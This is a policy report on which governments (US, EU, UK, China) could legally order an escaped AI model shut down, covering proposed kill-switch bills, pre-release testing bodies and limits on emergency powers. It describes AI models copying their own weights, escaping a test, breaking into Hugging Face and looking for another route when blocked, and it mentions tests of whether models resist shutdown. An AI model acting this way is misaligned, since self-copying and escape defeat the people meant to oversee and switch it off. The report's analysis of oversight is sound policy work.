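- The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize computers involved in a crime. It has done something bolder with malicious software. In 2021 a court let it remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private computers without telling the owners first. That operation came about six weeks after the attacks became public. Agents would also need grounds to believe that there had been a crime, which is hard to show if the model paid for its computers and has attacked nobody.
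- The Commerce Department could send another letter under its export controls, as it did over Claude Fable 5. Weights that leave for a foreign data centre look much more like an export than an answer in a chat window does. But the letter would bind the developer, which has already lost control of the copy.
- CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, and to nobody else.
- The president can take over or close wire communication facilities under the Communications Act of 1934, once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. Lawyers do not know whether a cloud data centre counts.
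- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions, but the threat has to come from abroad.

The Stafford Act, which mattered so much in March 2020, would pay for help and let FEMA assign work to other agencies, but it would not authorize anyone to close a data centre. Executive Order 14409 adds no power to act in an emergency, since its model reviews require the developer's consent and take place before release.

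No American official has clear legal power to order a cloud company to turn off an escaped model that has not yet committed a crime. Officials would probably improvise, and the companies would probably comply, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But improvised orders can also do harm, as the 18 days without Fable 5 illustrate. Mistakenly shutting down a large cloud region would disrupt the hospitals, banks and shops that depend on it.

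### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

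Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that most leading American developers, though not Meta, signed in 2025 gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code expressly counts a model copying out its own weights as such a breach. Of the reporting rules in force, this one fits the scenario best.

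The Commission's powers over the model itself fit less well. The Act deals mainly with models on the European market and exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. Recalling a model from sale also would not stop a copy that nobody is selling. If the rented computers are in Europe, national cybersecurity regulators may be more useful, because a separate EU directive lets them give large cloud companies binding instructions on preventing or remedying an incident. Each of the 27 member states has its own regulators, so the developer would first have to learn which country the computers were in.

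Mengesha and colleagues also list Article 73 of the Act, on serious incidents, as in force since August 2026. But that article concerns "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and in July the EU postponed the duties for those systems, the main ones until December 2027. The rules on general-purpose models went ahead on schedule.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AISI is one of the best-equipped public testing bodies, but it has no statutory powers. Developers do not have to tell it anything, and it cannot order a shutdown.

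Ministers would have to rely on general law. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 they can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent, and existing powers are not enough. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including ordering a British data centre to cut off a customer. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has made such regulations, even for COVID-19. Ministers would have to satisfy themselves that a model that had so far only copied itself threatened damage on that scale, and government lawyers would be considering that question for the first time.

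British planners have thought about emergencies more systematically than most, but their method screens out AI emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues note that the national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The risk register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse over time, not as an acute emergency. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the government's response capabilities, which Mengesha and colleagues consider the only current British route to preparing for an acute AI crisis. They found no body responsible for working out what capabilities the response to such a crisis would need.

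### China and the incident channel

China comes closest to having a single command. Its emergency law places every kind of disaster under one system led by the Party and the central government. The disaster's severity, on a four-grade scale, determines which level of government takes charge. In February 2025 China added AI security to the risks in its national emergency plan, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Rules that took effect that November require companies to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report within one. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the State Council to restrict network traffic in a region during a major incident.

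If a Chinese developer's model copied itself to a Chinese cloud company, officials could easily find someone with the authority to order a shutdown. The first report is more likely to be the weak point. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. A manager who must report significant failures within four hours has some reason to decide that a failure was not significant if it could end his career. The four-hour rule was also written for cyberattacks and does not clearly cover a model's own misbehaviour.

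The scenario gets worse if the copy crosses from one country to the other. On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A channel lets one side warn the other that a strange program may be running in its data centres and explain that it is not an attack, which could be the most valuable message of the crisis. It does not give either government the right to have the other's computers switched off. The FSA and the New York Fed spoke by phone throughout the Lehman weekend, but the calls did not help them agree.

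### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually plan by listing risks, estimating how likely and how bad each one is, and preparing for those ranked highest. Mengesha and colleagues think this fails for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. As an example of the method failing, they cite British planning before COVID-19, when influenza was at the top of the national risk register. They propose that governments instead identify the abilities they would need across many possible futures and start with those that come up most often.

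Their method has three steps, starting with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI used in biological attacks, and AI used in cyberattacks. To avoid favouring particular scenarios, they choose three yes-or-no questions for each class and look for a scenario for every combination of answers, up to eight in a class. For loss of control, the questions are whether the AI is concentrated in a few hands or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun improving itself. In the 2000s, an unbalanced set of scenarios skewed the list of capabilities that American planners derived, because 12 of the 15 involved terrorism.

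Next they define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", and identify 65 of them. A rater answers three yes-or-no questions for each pair of capability and scenario.

1. Is the capability applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
2. Could a competent government deploy it in time without special preparation?
3. Is it necessary, so that the response fails without it?

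The rater then scores its effectiveness (E) and harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity (S) from 1 to 3, where 3 means a threat to human existence.

The last step turns the ratings into priorities. A government picks a rule that reflects what it cares about, and the method calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies that rule. A cautious "no-regret" rule counts a scenario if the capability is applicable, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. A "worst-case" rule counts it only if the capability is necessary, E is at least 2 and S is 3. Because the method never multiplies the ratings into a single score, a new government with different priorities can apply a new rule to the same table.

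Coordination is useful in nearly every scenario but rarely enough. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share.

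They found the government least ready for loss-of-control scenarios, such as the escaped model. In 62 per cent of the pairings for these scenarios, the government would need a capability it could not improvise in time, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do some of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each of the 12 right, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of getting them all right.

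That result has serious limitations, most of which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two people rating each. The raters were the researchers themselves, guessing about actions no state has taken. The figure of 12 is the highest for any scenario, not an average. The team may also have rated the most obviously important capabilities first, in which case the other 52 would be needed less often. The method assumes a generally competent government and does not measure what any real one can do, and it sets no triggers. The percentages are best read as an illustration of what a larger panel of experts could produce.

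The resulting advice is more robust than the numbers, because it costs little and hardly depends on them. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which institution, and if possible which office, would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, and to check which contacts they already have among developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. They cite research by the policy institute Chatham House, which found that governments were still building their response networks during the 2008 crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

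The obvious American candidates to lead the response to the escaped model are CISA, the FBI, NIST's centre and the Force, and Wiles could choose between them with a memo. The lead body would also need powers and money, which HHS lacked when it was lead agency in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

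## Proposals for emergency authority over AI

A White House memo can name a lead agency for AI emergencies, but giving that agency new powers requires a law. Since July 2026, members of Congress and California's governor have proposed laws that would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Other proposals would create a permanent body to test models, or have agencies plan and rehearse emergency responses using their existing powers.

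### Orders to shut down a model

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Several of the largest developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He changed his mind after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. On 18 September, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he told state agencies to recommend how to require a shutdown switch and expand incident reporting.

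Newsom released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four outside experts who advised on it. They include Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI safety institute.

Under the recommendations, developers would be the first required to contain a problem. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that they would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud suppliers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and cut off users. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. State officials would step in only if the developer could not or would not act.

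Under a California proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of an AI model, before issuing an emergency order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

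The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. It returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under a proposed ballot initiative, a commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities, according to *All Initiatives* from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

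The narrowest bill in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it in certain emergencies.

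Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends.

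Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

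Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would stop work first and write the rules afterwards. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before anyone deployed them. The bill would also permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Some violations could carry 20 years in prison.

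| | California's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State officials | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | The commerce secretary | Congress for the pause, then a new department |
| Trigger | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the company fails to act | An incident that the bill covers | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Training with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
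| How long | Until the imminent danger passes, unless a court suspends the order | No limit reported | No limit reported | Until federal safety rules exist; the superintelligence ban is permanent |
| Deadline for companies to report | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe | 15 days | Not reported | Not reported |

All of these bills would fill a gap like the one at Lehman Brothers, where no authority could close the firm. But resolution can also protect a firm's customers. When the FDIC took over Washington Mutual, it had a buyer ready, and depositors kept access to their money. An order to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use every day would leave them without it within minutes, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June when Claude Fable 5 went offline. California's rule about the least restrictive measure and the option in Lieu's bill to slow a system down would both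 help. Nobody has yet proposed the equivalent of a bridge bank, such as an older, safer model that the developer must keep ready for essential customers.

Reporting deadlines matter as much as the power to order a shutdown, because officials cannot act on a danger they don't know about. Under Lieu's bill, they might not hear of one for 15 days. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits in one day. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would be a large improvement on its present 15 days, though a program that can copy itself could spread widely even in 48 hours.

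A shutdown order would not have done much about the Hugging Face attack either. By the time OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, they had finished and the company was already shutting them down. The best time to intervene was when the alarm was raised on 27 June, but no official knew about it. A wider duty to report might have revealed the alarm, and someone outside the company could then have asked why the test was still running.

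Lieu's bill would probably not have covered the attack, even though he announced the bill soon afterwards. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and a system only if a company offers it to others. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and they escaped during a test. The testing exemption is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke models into dangerous behaviour and should not have to report every success. But it should end when a model gets out of the test environment.

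The Fable 5 dispute is a closer match for California's plan. Anthropic had declined a request to pause the release, so officials could have claimed the company was refusing to act. They would then have needed compelling evidence, and Anthropic could have challenged it in court. A deadline for the judge to rule, like the 24-hour limit in the Dodd-Frank Act, would make this safeguard much stronger.

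Officials who must prove that a catastrophe is "imminent" before they can act may wait, as some members of the World Health Organization's emergency committee wanted to do in January 2020 because the virus had hardly spread outside China. California's alternative trigger, a serious risk of losing control, is valuable because it lets officials act before anyone is hurt.

#### If several bodies can give the order

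If California and Congress both passed these bills, the state, Homeland Security and the commerce secretary could each order the same company to stop. This overlap would protect against a timid official, as the FDIC's pressure on Washington Mutual's reluctant supervisor did, but it would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each of the three had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown in a false alarm, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14 per cent.

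Congress could prevent the overlap by overriding state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would block much of what California wants. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. If the states lose their powers and the federal official then hesitates, nobody else can act, as happened in England in March 2020. In the United States that month, California's governor issued a stay-at-home order without waiting for Washington.

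The Sanders–Casar bill would not require anyone to spot an emergency, since its pause would already apply. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It would also make every advanced model wait for a department that does not exist. Even with an experienced agency like FDA, hospital laboratories had to wait in February 2020 for permission to use their own tests. But FDA's refusal to rush the vaccines gave doctors a reason to trust them.

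### Models that anyone can download

Shutdown orders work best on models that run only on their developer's computers or on a cloud service under contract. Users of an open-weight model may hold their own copies, because the developer has published the weights. According to Al Bayan, California officials acknowledge in their report that it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers.

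An order could still slow the spread. Officials could tell a hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running it for customers, but they would need powers over those companies as well as the developer. Neither step would delete the copies on private machines or in other countries, and anybody with a copy could put it online again.

Lieu's bill would miss most of these models, because a developer that gives a model away is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from offering it, which is the bill's threshold. A company that did cross the threshold would have to keep the ability to shut the system down. It cannot do that once others have downloaded the weights, so the bill would in effect ban it from publishing them. Supporters who want that result should argue for it openly, because open-weight models are useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used one to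 investigate the July attack after commercial models refused to help.

Once a virus is spreading among strangers, health officials can no longer stop it by isolating the first patients, so they turn to protecting everyone else. The equivalent for a dangerous open-weight model is to repair the software flaws it can exploit, which is why the Treasury's planned clearinghouse matters. Otherwise, such a model can be controlled only before its developer publishes it, and for that somebody has to test it first.

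### Who would test models before release

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

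Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe Hassabis's version in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

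This would address a gap, because the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tests models only by agreement with their developers, and no American body has a duty to test them. But the gap would remain as long as companies could opt out. The SEC's voluntary programme for Lehman had the same weakness. Hassabis's second stage would close the gap only if Congress, or an agency with the legal power, made the tests compulsory.

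Nguyen and his co-authors see five unresolved questions. Two of them have worked on AI in government, one at the NSA and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

- **Independence.** Before 2008, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings lost the public's trust in the crisis. FINRA's answer is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but critics worry that the public members drift towards industry's concerns.
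- **National security.** A body that has tested every company's unreleased models would hold secrets that foreign spies want. Too much secrecy would turn it into a branch of the intelligence services, and too little would let dangerous findings leak or go unexamined.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body that industry pays for as the judge of international standards.
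- **Access and talent.** Today companies decide what testers may see, one release at a time, and most of the people able to do the testing work for those companies.
- **Measurement.** Models reach the top of existing tests, results come without honest margins of error, and a certificate describes a model that may change the next week.

The first question is urgent because OTS gave good ratings for years to Washington Mutual, whose fees helped fund the agency. AI testers already face a milder version of this pressure. Rif Saurous of the testing organization METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs".

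The main problem with AI audits is that an auditor wants its customer to hire it again, and there are two main remedies. Under the plan by Nguyen et al., only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and research organizations such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would run the evaluations. In California, the state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and might assign them to companies so that no company chose its own. The second remedy is simpler and addresses the main problem directly.

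A review 30 days before release would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI would not have submitted its research model, because it did not plan to release it, and Anthropic improved Mythos Preview without giving it a new name. A similar problem arose during COVID-19, when FDA reviewed CDC's test before contamination during manufacture spoiled the kits. Nguyen et al. therefore want access to companies' internal models, and they would certify a company's processes and monitoring instead of a single version of its model.

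#### A council of agencies

In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The plan includes a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would coordinate the agencies and report regularly to Congress on new risks and the options for dealing with them.

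A working council would have improved several handoffs in 2026. In April, its members could have asked why CISA, which defends civilian networks, had no access to Mythos Preview while the NSA was using it. In June, they could have asked the Commerce Department's export officials whether they had consulted CAISI before writing to Anthropic. But a council could not have made a cloud company cut off an escaped model. Like the Financial Stability Oversight Council, it could only bring regulators together and recommend that they act. The Super Intelligence Force already does some of this coordinating work, though it has no basis in law.

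A law would make the council harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee that the council functioned. A law also created the White House pandemic office, which had no staff by the summer of 2025. Requiring regular reports to Congress might help, because members would notice if the reports stopped.

### Preparing with the powers that exist

Most of what Egan and her co-authors recommend requires money and attention more than new authority. They want the government to get better at knowing what AI systems can do, changing policy quickly, and containing incidents.

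For the first, they would make CAISI the government's lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly. They ask Congress to protect AI whistleblowers. They also want officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. For the second, agencies would write contingency plans for particular scenarios and agree policies with allies. For the third, AI companies would help CISA update its incident manuals and join a centre for sharing threat information. Agencies, companies and non-profits would hold regular exercises, and each serious incident would be reviewed afterwards under a standing procedure.

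Their main argument is that AI develops faster than governments normally make policy, so early rules have to rest partly on projections. Defences also take time to build, and a government that waits for complete evidence may get it only when a disaster occurs. They add that a disaster could also set back AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades.

Officials have since followed only some of this advice. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, which fits the recommendation to work on incident response even with adversaries. But the June executive order gave no task to CAISI, the agency the plan would have put in charge.

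Rehearsals have also tended to achieve little when nobody had to act on the results. Crimson Contagion exposed the disagreement about who was in charge, and officials had not settled it when the pandemic arrived. An AI exercise would be more useful if a named official had to report within a few months on each fault it exposed.

#### What Chatham House learned from three crises

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) ask what governments should prepare if they cannot agree on AI rules now. They think competition between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible until a crisis changes what leaders will accept. That opportunity would be brief, so governments would need to have drafts, experts and contacts ready beforehand.

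Besides the financial crisis and COVID-19, they studied WannaCry, a malicious program that locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It struck over a third of the trusts that run England's state hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their systems because they did not get central advice early enough. An independent security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used two months before the attack, but many organizations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it.

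| Crisis | Kind of response | What helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Interventionist: central banks and finance ministries took charge | The harm hit all major economies at once, and the institutions already existed | Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Networked: companies and cyber agencies shared information informally | People trusted the technical experts, and the problem was narrow | It produced few international rules, because no institution had jurisdiction |
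| COVID-19 | Improvised: each country chose its own policy | Vaccines eventually reduced the death rate | Governments disputed the facts and put national interests first, and WHO could not enforce anything |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis leads to good governance when it harms the major powers alike, when its causes are clear, and when trusted institutions already exist and have concentrated authority. Their account of 2008 is a little too favourable. They write that officials understood well how financial trouble spreads and so could diagnose the crisis quickly. Yet no regulator knew who would lose money if Lehman failed, and authority was divided the weekend before its bankruptcy. Their description better fits the weeks afterwards, when governments guaranteed banks and central banks lent freely. Their point about existing institutions still holds, because the FDIC had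 handled failing banks for decades and sold Washington Mutual in an evening.

WannaCry is the closest of the three to an AI emergency, but it was also the one where luck helped most. The program had a weakness that one outsider could exploit, and it could not change its own methods. An AI agent blocked on one route may look for another, as OpenAI's agents did when the company resumed its tests in July. The problems at the hospitals carry over more directly. Hospitals lacked advice and had not installed an available patch, and they would be strained in the same way if AI models discovered many new software flaws in a short time.

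The Chatham House paper recommends giving AI safety and security institutes, such as Britain's AISI, formal duties in a crisis, with the money and political access to carry them out. Teams of experts from allied institutes would help diagnose the problem and limit its spread. This would put the people who know most about the models close to decision-makers. But AISI depends on developers' consent, and a company may share less with testers who could later help shut down its product. The CDC's experience in 2020 is another reason for caution, because it had excellent scientists but gave the urgent job of producing a test to a small laboratory that had never manufactured anything.

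Its second main recommendation is to draft international agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of coolant gases. An American-led draft had existed for years, so negotiators could move quickly when the politics changed. An AI agreement would fix its main obligations in advance, let governments adapt other parts to the crisis, and rely on enforcement bodies that already work. It might also set "red lines", such as AI help in designing biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger a set response.

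A prepared text could have helped during the Lehman weekend, when British and American officials discovered that each expected the other's taxpayers to bear the risk. But Kigali dealt with a slow problem, and negotiators could still take months to finish the text. The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement suggests how hard it is to agree on the parts that require sacrifices when there is no emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a ready draft still depends on political will. A draft would most realistically speed up negotiations in the weeks after an emergency, because no country will ratify a treaty in the first two days.

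Some proposals would give each government emergency powers for the first days of an AI crisis. These powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on an AI system, subject to court review and public scrutiny.

### How far emergency powers should go

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the strongest case against broad powers in an October 2026 essay, which starts with existing law. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but a governor could already apply them to an AI company.

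Public fear puts pressure on officials, which makes them more likely to declare an AI emergency before there is one and less likely to end it. In a recent poll, 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought it moderately or significantly likely.

During COVID-19, new limits on governors' emergency powers came slowly, after governors had already used the powers and the argument over limits had become partisan. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck it down. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states passed their own limits.

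Cato's proposed limits concern the trigger, approval, duration and scope of an emergency.

- Governors would need objective, verifiable findings, ideally from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, and nor would a company's own warning that nobody had checked.
- A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
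- Every declaration would have a fixed end, and each renewal would need a fresh vote and fresh evidence.
- The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated laws.

The suspension of Fable 5 supports this view better than anything in the essay does. Commerce officials issued an order with no end date, based on disputed evidence that no outsider had checked, while the government was already quarrelling with the company. Even people who think the jailbreak was dangerous have reason to worry that the next administration could do the same to a company it dislikes.

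Supporters of early legislation reply that rules written during a crisis come too late. Britain needed six months to pass an emergency law for Northern Rock, which would be far too slow if a model escaped. Officials who lack a suitable power use an unsuitable one instead, as Commerce did. A narrow shutdown law with a court deadline would therefore restrain the government more than having no law.

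Cato would accept much of this, since its essay also argues for settling the rules in advance. The disagreement is about the first days. Cato says none of its limits would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis. That is true of the 14-day vote and the fixed end date but doubtful for the trigger, because an independent body needs time to reach a finding. After the Fable 5 ban, Anthropic, the government and Amazon took about two weeks to review one jailbreak.

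Objective triggers can also measure the wrong thing. Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank both reported enough capital to satisfy their supervisors until shortly before they failed. In AI, Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest hacking tasks, so a trigger based on those tasks could not distinguish it from a more capable model. Drafters who insist on a measurable threshold would have to revise it every few months.

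One way to settle the dispute is to require less evidence to start a shutdown than to continue it. An official could order a shutdown for a few days on reasonable grounds, with immediate access to a judge. Extending it would require an independent technical finding and, after two weeks, a vote by the legislature. California's recommendations partly follow this approach. They include court review and a duty to withdraw an order when the danger passes, but UA.News reports no fixed end date or legislative vote.

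The vote could also be hard to hold during a congressional recess. In mid-September 2026, the House of Representatives had several AI bills waiting and one week left before a break that lasted until after the November elections. An order issued during such a break would lapse unless members returned to vote on it. Cato would consider that the correct outcome, since lawmakers who will not return presumably do not believe there is an emergency. But an escaped model could still be running when the order expired.
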